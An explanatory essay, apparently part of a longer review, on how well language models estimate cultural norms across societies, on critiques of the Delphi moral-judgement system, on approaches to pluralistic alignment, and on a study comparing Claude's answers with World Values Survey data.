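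Together, these two errors mean that naming the society helps very little in a typical case. Suppose a model gets a scenario's worldwide average exactly right and errs only about how each society departs from it. Its squared error, as a share of the error from giving every society the worldwide average, is

1 + c² − 2cr

where c is compression and r is the correlation across societies. For Model 1 in the invented example, this is 0.25, so its estimates remove three-quarters of the error. For a scenario with GPT-5's average values, c = 0.49 and r = 0.27, it is about 0.98. GPT-5's estimates for particular societies would then remove only about 2% of the error.

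The models were much better at ranking scenarios within a society, which is the easier task because norms vary more between situations than between societies. But they exaggerated the differences between scenarios, with ratings spread 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as people's. Their ratings were also slightly stricter, averaging 0.19 to 0.64 points lower than people's.

The researchers also compared the models with individual participants, as in the American study, but the results were far less impressive. On average across societies, Claude Opus 4.6 was closer to the survey averages than 82% of participants, while the other three models beat only 46–58%. The results also varied by society. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 99% of participants in one society and 4% in another.

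### Kissing, talking and reading a newspaper

The models' grasp of cultural differences depended heavily on the behaviour. These are GPT-5's correlations across societies for some of the 15 behaviours, each averaged over ten situations:

| Behaviour | Correlation across societies |
|---|---|
| Kissing | 0.62 |
| Flirting | 0.58 |
| Cursing | 0.42 |
| Listening to music on headphones | 0.31 |
| Arguing | 0.16 |
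| Using a mobile phone | 0.12 |
| Bargaining | 0.12 |
| Reading a newspaper | 0.11 |
| Talking | 0.07 |

The other models ranked the behaviours in much the same order. Eriksson and colleagues noticed that GPT-5 did better on behaviour that people consider vulgar. They registered this as a prediction before testing the other three models, and it held for all three, even after they accounted for how much societies differ on each scenario.

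They suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in vulgar behaviour. This is plausible, since a travel writer is likely to warn visitors about kissing in public but has little reason to mention where reading a newspaper in company seems slightly odd. The explanation remains provisional because the study covered only 15 behaviours and did not examine the models' training text.

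The models also made smaller errors for more developed societies. Most or all of this advantage disappeared when the researchers accounted for how unusual a society's norms are and how widely its ratings vary between scenarios. It is therefore unclear whether the models know more about developed societies or whether those societies' norms are easier to guess.

Most of the models were no better at estimating how norms had changed. They estimated ratings from twenty years earlier, and the changes these implied were compared with those measured between Gelfand's survey and the Global Study. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the direction of change right for 65% of scenarios, whereas always answering "more permissive" would have been right for 56%. The other three models scored 46–52%. Without the headphones scenarios, their estimates had essentially no correlation with the measured changes.

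### Changing the question

Testing the models in English might underestimate their knowledge of these norms, so Eriksson and colleagues repeated 30 scenarios in the survey languages of 16 societies. Correlations across societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12. The models' estimates also varied more between societies, though still less than the survey averages did.

Greater variation is useful only if it matches real differences between societies. The researchers also asked the models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. The extra variation from using a society's own language matched the real differences better in two models but not in the other two. The comparison between Algeria and Saudi Arabia is particularly clear because both used the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models recovered the measured differences between these two countries, in English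 or in Arabic.

The Global Study's participants were mostly students, so the researchers also asked GPT-5 specifically about university students. Its average correlation across societies rose only from 0.28 to 0.30. Asking directly how appropriate an act was, or using a scale from 0 to 100, did not solve the problem either.

When the researchers named no society, three models' answers were closest to those they gave for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's answers were closest to those it gave for Australia, with the United States second. But when the researchers compared these default answers with the real ratings from all 90 societies, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th in closeness, depending on the model. A host who asks a chatbot about second helpings without saying where she lives may therefore get advice based on a slightly inaccurate picture of American norms.

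#### Missing knowledge or a poor question?

Eriksson and colleagues cannot tell whether the models lack information about particular societies or have it but fail to turn it into accurate ratings. A general tendency to give middling ratings would not explain the results, because the same models exaggerated the differences between scenarios. Users get poor advice in either case, but the distinction matters to dataset builders because better questions might be enough to get accurate ratings from models that already have the information.

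The survey is also limited because its samples do not represent whole populations. Some of the models' apparent errors about which societies are stricter may therefore be errors in the survey. Sampling is less likely to explain why all four models roughly halved the differences.

The study did not test newer models, which may do better, although several of them, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, were used to help prepare the paper. GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5 at distinguishing societies, but this is weak evidence about progress because GPT-5 reasoned before answering and GPT-5.4 did not.

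### Learning norms from experience

Reading is only one way to learn norms. Worley argued in 2018 that a machine should learn them from people's reactions to what it does. Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026) tested a similar idea in simulation in *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*.

They built 1,264 scenarios set in China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. The norms came from CultureBank and from CultureForest, which draws on the Cultural Atlas. In each scenario, one language model plays a local person and another, the learner, tries to get the local to agree to something. The local is told to agree only if the learner follows the relevant norms, and never to explain them. For instance, in a version of the dinner from the ask-again town, the learner might be a host who wants the guest to stay for tea. The guest would agree only if the host had offered more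 stew after the first refusal.

After up to four turns, the model playing the local also judges the learner against a checklist of norms. The learner scores 1 for following all of them, 0 for following some, and −1 for any faux pas. The average score is therefore the share of conversations with perfect conduct minus the share with a faux pas. Reaching the goal does not count towards the score.

The researchers tested six small models, each with three aids:

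- **Reasoning:** at every turn, the learner thinks through its goal, the situation and the norms that might apply.
- **Turn-by-turn memory:** at every turn, the learner infers what the other person believes, wants and intends, and stores some of this for later conversations.
- **Reflective memory:** after each conversation, the learner reviews the transcript and its score and writes down the norms it has inferred. In later conversations, it receives its notes from the most similar earlier ones.

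Only reflective memory helped all six models. Gemma4-E4B improved the most, from 0.13 to 0.34. Qwen3-8B rose from −0.17 to 0.01, which means it still committed a faux pas about as often as it behaved perfectly. Turn-by-turn memory lowered the scores of both Llama models. Liu and colleagues think such frequent updates may amplify chance features of a single conversation.

The learners saw each scenario three times and always received their earlier notes on it, so part of the gain came from retrying the same problem. The notes also helped in new scenarios, which are a better test, by 0.12 points for Gemma4-E4B and 0.06 for Qwen3-8B.

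In a smaller test, the researchers reversed 15 norms, for example by replacing respect for seniors with respect for children. Gemma4-E4B is very unlikely to have learned these reversed norms from its training text. With reflective memory, it improved from −0.42 to −0.03, so it apparently learned something from the interactions.

A model could infer a norm and still fail to follow it. The two Gemma models wrote notes that were about equally close to the real norms, but with those notes the larger model scored 0.34 and the smaller one only 0.16. Some notes were also too vague to be much use. For example, one real norm was that a Japanese host often greets everyone with a short speech before turning to business, but the learner wrote only to respect the host's pace and not rush to start the discussion.

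#### A guest who keeps score

The learner in this simulation gets better feedback than a machine would get from real people. It reflects on its conversations using a score from a judge that is given the correct norms. Two human evaluators accepted 92% of a sample of the judge's verdicts. Real people don't give scores, and a polite guest may hide her disappointment. The simulated local was also sometimes too helpful, and gave the norm away in 8% of the 60 successful conversations that were checked.

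The simulation also depends on the kind of dataset that learning from experience might replace, because the norms on its checklist come from CultureBank. If CultureBank is wrong about a custom, the simulated local will enforce the mistake and the learner will adopt it. Real people would not need a checklist, but collecting their reactions at scale would require access to widely used products, which EthicsNet never had. The results suggest that a machine could use such reactions without expensive retraining, since the learners kept their notes outside the model.

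### The data that would add most

Another collection of written norms would probably add the least. Etiquette guides and posts about culture shock are already on the web, where language models can learn from them. In the NORMCRAFT tests, showing a model three examples worked about as well as training it for the task. New written norms are still useful for customs that local people have never described online, but dataset builders would have to seek those out.

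Measured ratings from many societies would add more, because they contain information that people seldom write down. Some evidence suggests that models can learn from survey answers. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) fine-tuned seven models on the World Values Survey. The models' predictions improved even for countries and questions missing from the training data, and for a separate international survey. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) used a collection of public-opinion data 6.5 times larger than earlier ones, and found that predictions kept improving as the data grew.

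However, more survey data may not fix compression. In the World Values Survey experiment, even the fine-tuned models' predictions varied less between countries than people's answers did. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) gives an extreme example. On one question, GPT-4o and a model fine-tuned on survey answers each matched 79% of people's answers, but neither model's answers varied at all, while people's varied substantially. A model can score well on accuracy by always giving the most common answer, so builders should also reward models for reproducing the differences between societies.

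These experiments concerned values and opinions, so expecting the same benefit for everyday conduct is an extrapolation. It would be sensible to test this by training a model on the Global Study's ratings, with some societies and behaviours held out for evaluation.

New surveys should concentrate on ordinary behaviour such as talking, bargaining and using a phone, where the models were weakest. Asking more people about shouting at funerals would add less. Surveys should also cover customs that the Global Study left out because they need a particular occasion, such as offering a guest a second helping. Researchers could ask a few dozen people in each society how appropriate it is for a host to offer more food after one, two and three refusals.

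## Can people's collected judgements settle how a machine should behave?

In October 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington put a program called Delphi online and let the public type in any action for it to judge. It answered "It's good" to helping a friend and "It's bad" to helping a friend spread fake news. Delphi is the largest test so far of whether a machine can learn right from wrong using collected judgements. It learned to predict its annotators' answers well, but critics denied that such predictions could establish how anyone should behave.

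### A textbook of 1.7 million judgements

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations that they assembled from five existing datasets. About 87% of the entries come from Social Chemistry 101, whose annotators had written 292,000 rules of thumb. The researchers turned these into 1.45 million entries by joining actions to their situations, rewording statements as questions and reversing judgements. For example, they reversed the rule that it is kind to protect people's feelings into the statement that it is rude to do so, with "No, it is kind" as the correct response. The Norm Bank therefore contains far fewer than 1.7 million independent human judgements.

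Delphi is based on T5, Google's general language model. The researchers used a version with extra training on common-sense questions, because judging whether a child may touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing what would happen. Fine-tuning on the Norm Bank took about three days. After that, Delphi could label any situation as positive, neutral or negative and give a short phrase such as "It's rude".

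Delphi was 92.8% accurate on situations left out of its training. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the work, reports 79.5% for GPT-4 and 60.2% for GPT-3. These figures make Delphi look better than it is, for two reasons. Crowdworkers judged only whether its answers to 1,000 test items were plausible, which is a lenient test, and the items came from the same collection as its training data. GPT-3's accuracy rose to 82.8% when its instructions included some examples, so a good part of its apparent moral ignorance was unfamiliarity with the test.

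Delphi needed surprisingly little of the Norm Bank. Trained on 0.1% of the examples, about 1,400, it scored 86.9% on an automatic measure, and the rest of the data added only about six percentage points. The underlying model had evidently already learned much of what the Norm Bank contains from ordinary text.

### Four million questions from the public

The public sent Delphi more than four million queries. Many of its answers reflected context very well. It labelled killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. But its answers also changed with details that should have made no difference. The first three pairs below come from Jiang and colleagues, and the last from Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*.

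| Situation | Answer | Reworded | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practising drums at 12:15pm | Okay | Practising drums at 12:30pm | Rude |
| Torturing a cat in secret | Cruel | Torturing a cat if others don't see it | Okay |
| Performing genocide | Wrong | Performing genocide if it creates jobs | Okay |
| Spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children | Okay | Spending $15 billion on them | Wasteful |

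Jiang and colleagues attribute the genocide answer to words that usually accompany good actions. People seldom mention creating jobs except in praise, and adding the phrase reversed the verdict. Visitors also got racist and sexist answers fairly easily. According to Carnegie Council, the website gained a disclaimer within days, and soon after, visitors had to tick three boxes accepting terms and conditions before asking anything.

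To measure one kind of bias, the researchers combined 38 rights from the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, making statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall, and with 6.1% of those about groups such as the poor and the homeless. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", overall disagreement fell to 0.2%. Some of the errors may therefore have been fair descriptions of a world in which poor people's rights often go unprotected. A user could not tell from Delphi's answer alone whether it was describing how the world is or how it should be.

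### An average is not an ethics

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argued that making Delphi more accurate would not fix it, because the task itself was a mistake. They compared the task with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. Anyone can check an ox's weight on a set of scales, but moral judgements have no such check, so in their view it is a category error to treat the average judgement as the right one. The average often reflects the status quo. In parts of Europe, for example, most people hold hostile views of the Roma, and a model trained on their judgements could learn the same hostility.

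Talat and colleagues also objected to the authority Delphi gave to these averages. They argued that a program which generates moral judgements creates and reinforces norms, whatever its builders intended, because calling an act wrong means saying that people should not do it. Societies revise their norms through open disagreement, as they did over slavery, but people cannot argue with an average of strangers' opinions, and nobody is clearly accountable for it. The crowdworkers did not know what new verdicts the program would produce from their labels and had no control over them, a situation Talat and colleagues called "populism without democracy".

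They also had a more practical complaint about the data. Delphi called drinking soy milk "bad" for someone allergic to soy, which is unwise but hardly unethical. It answered "you shouldn't" to both a Mormon and a pregnant woman drinking coffee, although the first is a matter of religion and the second of health. A machine that cannot distinguish these reasons cannot detect when one of them no longer applies.

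#### The authors' reply

Jiang and colleagues answered an earlier version of this critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), when they revised their paper. They said that Delphi was descriptive. The World Values Survey also reports what most people in a country think about moral questions, and nobody supposes that its organisers endorse the answers. Concluding that everyone ought to follow the dominant opinion would take further arguments. Jiang and colleagues did not offer any, and they opposed using Delphi to make real decisions.

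This reply is only partly convincing. The World Values Survey reports what share of people in each country gave each answer. Delphi's "It's wrong" comes without a percentage or a country, so it reads as a verdict. An answer such as "most of the American workers we paid would call this wrong" would have matched the evidence. Jiang and colleagues also cite research which found that people are more likely to say an action should be avoided if they believe most people try to avoid it. If so, a machine that states the majority view could strengthen it, much as Talat and colleagues feared.

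The critics' own alternative has limits, however. They would prefer machines that, like seat belts, are safe without making moral judgements. But unlike a seat belt, a robot or chatbot that deals with people must either interrupt a conversation or wait, and its builders need some basis for choosing how it behaves in such situations.

The 2025 paper makes narrower claims. It says that Delphi predicts the judgements of US participants, mainly educated white crowdworkers, and is not ready to be an authoritative guide to everyday ethical decisions. It still calls the Norm Bank a "textbook" of moral judgements, though the Norm Bank only records what one group of people thought.

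#### Working from both ends

Both papers appeal to the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951, he proposed collecting people's judgements of many cases and looking for the principles behind them. In 1971, he argued that ethical theory must also use principles of justice to correct the judgements. In this method, known as *reflective equilibrium*, a person revises either the judgements or the principles, whichever seem less secure, until the two fit together. Jiang and colleagues use it to answer the charge that contradictory judgements cannot produce a coherent ethics. Moral philosophers always start from conflicting intuitions, and much of their work is sorting them out.

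That is right, but it means that the judgements are where the work begins. In the 2025 paper, the researchers tried a small part of the remaining work with a system called Delphi-Hybrid:

1. It rewords the situation and breaks it into parts, such as "shooting a bear" and "saving your child".
2. It collects Delphi's judgement of each part and each rewording.
3. It adds judgements derived from ten written rules, such as "do not kill", which come from the philosopher Bernard Gert.
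4. It marks the places where these judgements contradict each other, and finds the overall answer that leaves the fewest contradictions.

Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on deliberately difficult questions from the public, such as those about genocide for a greater good, but 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank. A small loss there would be expected if applying the rules sometimes overrides the annotators' judgements. Once principles can correct people's judgements, agreement with those judgements no longer fully measures success.

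### The missing premise

Without the machinery, the argument for following collected judgements is short:

1. People judge X acceptable.
2. Therefore, X is acceptable.

The conclusion does not follow, because the argument moves from a descriptive claim to a normative one. Philosophers have distrusted this step from "is" to "ought" since David Hume. To be valid, the argument needs the added premise that whatever people judge acceptable is acceptable.

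People's agreement about how to behave comes close to settling the matter for pure conventions, such as how many times to offer stew, because the agreement creates the custom. It plainly doesn't settle other questions of conduct, since slavery was wrong even where it was widely accepted.

A weaker premise is that people's judgements are evidence of what is right, even if they do not make it so. Jiang and colleagues mention this possibility without endorsing it. Someone who believes in objective moral truths could treat judgements like guesses at the number of marbles in a jar, where the average is usually closer than a single guess. The mathematics of averaging shows what this requires. Suppose everyone's guess has a shared error *b*, plus an individual error that varies independently with standard deviation *s*. The expected squared error of the average of *n* guesses is

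b² + s²/n

If people tend to guess 50 marbles too few (*b* = 50) and their guesses have a standard deviation of 200 (*s* = 200), one person's typical error is about 206 marbles. Averaging 100 people's guesses reduces it to about 54, but averaging a million reduces it only to about 50, because more guesses don't reduce the error that everyone shares. A prejudice held by most of a population is a shared error, so a larger dataset from the same population will reproduce it more precisely. Counting the marbles would reveal the shared error, but there is no equally direct way to check people's judgements about how a machine should behave.

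#### Perhaps a machine only needs to predict

A good reply is that a machine serving dinner may need only to predict what the people around it will accept, rather than know what is right. If a robot can predict that a guest will welcome a second offer of food but be annoyed by a fourth, it can look after her well without a theory of ethics. On this view, the conclusion of the argument is only that people will accept X, which the data can support.

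The reply still relies on somebody's unstated value judgement that the machine ought to do what people accept. This is reasonable for most manners, because their purpose is largely to put other people at ease, so those people's acceptance is nearly all that matters.

The defence fails when a norm harms a minority. Suppose a hotel in a town with widespread hostility to the Roma uses a machine to allocate breakfast tables. The machine correctly predicts that most guests will be happier if it seats a Roma family out of sight, but doing so would still be wrong. If three in every hundred annotators are Roma, the label for this conduct can be "97% acceptable" even when every Roma annotator objects.

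Keeping the full spread of answers in the dataset would preserve the objections, but it would not determine how much weight the machine should give them. Three objections from people whom an act humiliates should count for more than three from people who dislike the colour of the tablecloth, even though the percentages are identical. Weighting them differently requires a judgement about what people owe each other.

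The people harmed by a custom may not object to it. In the invented example where the women of the house eat only what the guests leave, some of the women might also label the custom "expected", either because they believe in it or because everyone else gives that answer.

### When norms conflict

Even where no norm is unjust, a machine often has to decide whose norm applies.

Visitor and host can conflict even when each behaves well by the standards they grew up with, as when a guest from the town where hosts offer once dines in the town where hosts ask again. In this case a mistake does little harm, and someone can ask.

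The interests of a machine's user and a bystander can also conflict. A man tells his household robot to vacuum at eleven at night. He owns the robot and the floor, but the neighbour downstairs is asleep. A dataset of users' preferences will favour vacuuming because it doesn't include the neighbour's.

The most serious conflicts are between a local norm and a basic right. For example, the three annotators of the Iranian norms described earlier labelled it "taboo" for a woman to travel abroad without her husband's permission. If a woman asks a chatbot to help her plan such a trip, an accurate record of the norm counts against helping her, but the Universal Declaration includes a right to leave any country. The record is still useful because the chatbot should warn her about the legal and social trouble she might face, and it can do so without treating the norm as an instruction.

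### Five answers

Researchers have proposed several ways for a machine to handle disagreement among people. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) names three of them. A *steerable* model faithfully adopts a particular perspective when directed to. An *Overton* model gives the whole range of reasonable answers, and is named after the Overton window, the range of views a society treats as acceptable in public debate. A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. Two other options are to follow the local majority, or to set a common minimum and allow variation above it.

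Suppose that in some town 70% of guests who decline once hope for a second offer, while 30% mean what they say. A host asks a chatbot whether to offer more stew:

| Approach | What the chatbot tells the host |
|---|---|
| Local majority | Offer again |
| Steerable | Whatever fits the customs she has told it to follow |
| Overton | Many guests here hope for a second offer and some do not, with the reasons for each |
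| Distributional | "Offer again" in 70% of conversations and "clear the dish" in the other 30% |
| Common minimum | Any of the above, as long as the guest is not allergic to the stew |

#### Following the local majority

Following the majority works best for small conventions among strangers, when there is no time to ask. A delivery robot has to pass people on one side of the pavement or the other, and the right side is the one most local people use. The main drawback is that the same people lose out every time. If the 30% of dinner guests who mean "no" are mostly immigrants, the machine will repeatedly make immigrants uncomfortable.

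A developer can also adopt this approach unintentionally. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a paper on language models in organisations, points out that the usual way of training on human feedback pools everyone's preferences, so it may encode one consensus set of values even when people hold several different sets.

#### Letting each user choose

Steering suits matters that concern mainly the user. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), it includes adapting a model to a culture and personalising it for one user. The guest from the one-offer town could tell her own assistant that she means what she says, so that it doesn't treat her according to her neighbours' average judgement.

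When users choose a model's values, other people bear the consequences without having a say, like the neighbour of the man with the vacuum cleaner. Users can also choose bad values on purpose, for example by asking for a persona that despises some group. And it is hard to check that a model has adopted the chosen values. *Whose Alignment?* found that, in one of the areas it tested, models were about equally accurate in their final decisions even though they differed greatly in how well they followed an organisation's way of deciding. An assistant could therefore give the right answer about stew using reasoning that would give the wrong answer about cake.

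#### Showing the range of reasonable views

An Overton answer is best when someone wants advice and has time to think, such as when deciding whether to tell a friend that her partner is unfaithful. Seeing the strongest considerations on each side helps users decide and leaves the decision to them. It also partly addresses Talat and colleagues' complaint, because users can see that people disagree and why. Long chatbot replies often include a few perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and trains a single small model to produce several perspectives, whereas earlier work combined the outputs of several models.

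A robot holding a dish of stew cannot present a range of reasonable answers, because it must either offer the stew or take it away. A deeper problem is that "reasonable" is ambiguous. If it means "common", the machine will present hostility to the Roma as one respectable option among several. If it means "defensible", somebody has to decide which views are defensible, and they cannot decide that by counting opinions.

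#### Matching the spread of opinion

A distributional model is useful for studying a population. For example, a researcher testing a questionnaire before paying for a real survey needs a model that gives minority answers as often as people do.

It is a poor guide to action. Suppose the host's guests are a random sample of the town. If the chatbot always recommends a second offer, it will be right for 70% of them. If it recommends a second offer 70% of the time, whoever the guest is, it will be right with probability

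0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

The guests who mean "no" benefit from this, since the advice now suits them 30% of the time instead of never. But the advice each host receives is random, and the machine does nothing to find out which kind of guest is at the table. If some people hold a prejudice, a distributional model will also express it in proportion to its popularity.

#### A common minimum

The last option is to fix a few requirements that hold everywhere, such as not endangering people or denying them basic rights, and leave the rest to local custom or personal choice. Two proposals described earlier take this approach. Bostock's EthicsNet competition entry includes core safeguards, and the system by Watson and colleagues checks an agent's plans against a universal standard. This is the only one of the five options that reliably protects the family at breakfast, and it can protect the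 sleeping neighbour if the requirements cover bystanders.

The main drawback of a minimum standard is that somebody has to write it, and cannot get it simply by counting opinions. Jiang and colleagues used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to test Delphi because it is widely accepted, but they acknowledge that some people may reject it. In their extreme example, the Declaration's ban on slavery overrides the opinion of anyone who supports slavery. The ban is right because of what slavery does to people, and would still be right if many people supported slavery. Whoever writes the minimum may also keep adding to it until it contains most of their own culture.

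For everyday conduct, it seems most sensible for a machine to respect a short list of basic rights and, beyond those, to follow local custom unless the people present say they want something else. If a guest says she really is full, the machine should stop offering food, even where the custom is to insist. This approach still requires judgement when two basic rights conflict or when the people present want different things.

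### Do written principles avoid the problem?

Some developers already write down how their models should behave. The AI company Anthropic trains its Claude models with a "constitution", a set of principles in ordinary language. In this method, called Constitutional AI, the model uses the principles to evaluate and revise its own answers. One principle is to choose the least discriminatory response. Anyone can read such a principle and object to it, which is impossible with 1.7 million labels. But the people who write the principles still come from particular cultures.

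#### Claude and the World Values Survey

*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) compares Claude Sonnet 4's answers to 55 World Values Survey items with data from 90 countries. The items cover subjects such as sex, religion, tolerance of neighbours and military rule. Claude answered each item five times. Its answers correlated most strongly with the national averages of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84), and most weakly with Libya's (0.28). The United States came 14th, at 0.77.

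On 31 of the 47 items with enough answers to compare, Claude's position was outside the range of all 90 national averages:

| Item | Claude | Lowest and highest national average |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality is justifiable (1–10) | 10 | 1.12–9.02 |
| Parents beating children is justifiable (1–10) | 1 | 1.23–6.01 |
| The army taking over, as a feature of democracy (1–11) | 1 | 2.87–8.58 |
| Income equality (1–10) | 2 | 4.37–9.37 |

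Pourdavood suggests that the wording of the principles causes this. An instruction to choose the *least* discriminatory response has no stopping point, so a model that applies it consistently reaches the end of the scale.

Claude's answers are more extreme than any nation's average, but many individuals could well share them. A country's average reaches 10 only if every respondent answers 10, whereas one person can easily do so. In the country that averaged 9.02 on homosexuality, some people must have answered 10. Pourdavood also deliberately chose items on which countries disagree most, so the study provides little evidence about ordinary manners.

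Another part of the study is closer to how people use chatbots. Pourdavood rewrote each item as a request for advice, such as one from a parent whose son has just come out as gay, and began some requests with "I'm writing to you from" and the name of one of 12 countries. Claude itself then rated where the advice fell on the survey's scale. A person checked 40 of the ratings and agreed closely. When a country was named, the advice stayed at the same point on the scale in 75% of the comparisons that Pourdavood could check against survey data. When it did move, it moved towards the named country's average 60% of the time. Claude explicitly deferred to the user's own culture or values in only 3.5% of its replies.

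One sentence about location is a weak cue, as Pourdavood acknowledges, and a fuller description of the user's circumstances might have had more effect. In an earlier study of GPT models by Tao and colleagues, telling the models to answer as a person from a particular country brought their answers closer to that country's for 71–81% of countries. Someone who mentions being in Egypt when asking for advice, however, is not asking the chatbot to pretend to be Egyptian.

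The study cannot show that the constitution caused any of this, because it included no model trained without one. It tested only two Claude models, Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 4.5, both from 2025. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found a similar lean towards secular and self-expression values in almost all the English replies of 21 language models, so the training text or other parts of the training process may explain much of it.

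Whether Claude's steadiness across countries is a fault depends on the survey question. A common minimum is supposed to be the same in every country, so a parent who asks about beating a child should get the same answer in Cairo as in Stockholm. Steadiness is harder to justify on how equal incomes should be, because reasonable people and whole countries disagree about it. The table above therefore mixes positions that belong in a common minimum with positions that arguably do not, and the survey data cannot show which are which.

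#### Asking the public to write the rules

If the problem is that a few people in one company write the principles, the obvious remedy is to ask more people. In 2023, Anthropic tried this in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans contributed through Polis, an online platform for collecting and comparing opinions, and the researchers trained a model on the resulting constitution. According to Pourdavood, this model had lower measured bias than the one trained on the constitution that researchers had written. The researchers acknowledged that the participants were not globally representative.

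In 2025, OpenAI asked about a thousand people from various countries to assess replies from its models, then compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how the models should behave.

A public vote on principles is another collection of judgements, so it has the same problem: a majority can vote for an unjust principle as easily as it can label an unjust act "acceptable". Agreeing on principles also leaves much of how to behave undecided. People in both dinner towns would vote for being considerate to guests, but they differ on what that involves.

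Still, people who vote on a rule in a public exercise know they are helping to decide how a machine will treat people, whereas Delphi's annotators were labelling sentences for other datasets and did not know their answers would become a machine's moral judgements. A fair procedure does not make a rule right, but it can give people a good reason to go along with one they think mistaken, as with many laws. That gives the developer a better justification than majority agreement alone.

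How well people's collected judgements justify a rule for a machine depends on the procedure behind them. The procedure needs participants from among the people the machine will affect, including bystanders and minorities, and a way to change the rule if it turns out badly. A thousand Americans can reasonably help decide how a chatbot should treat Americans, but they have no particular standing to decide how it should advise a family in Bangladesh.
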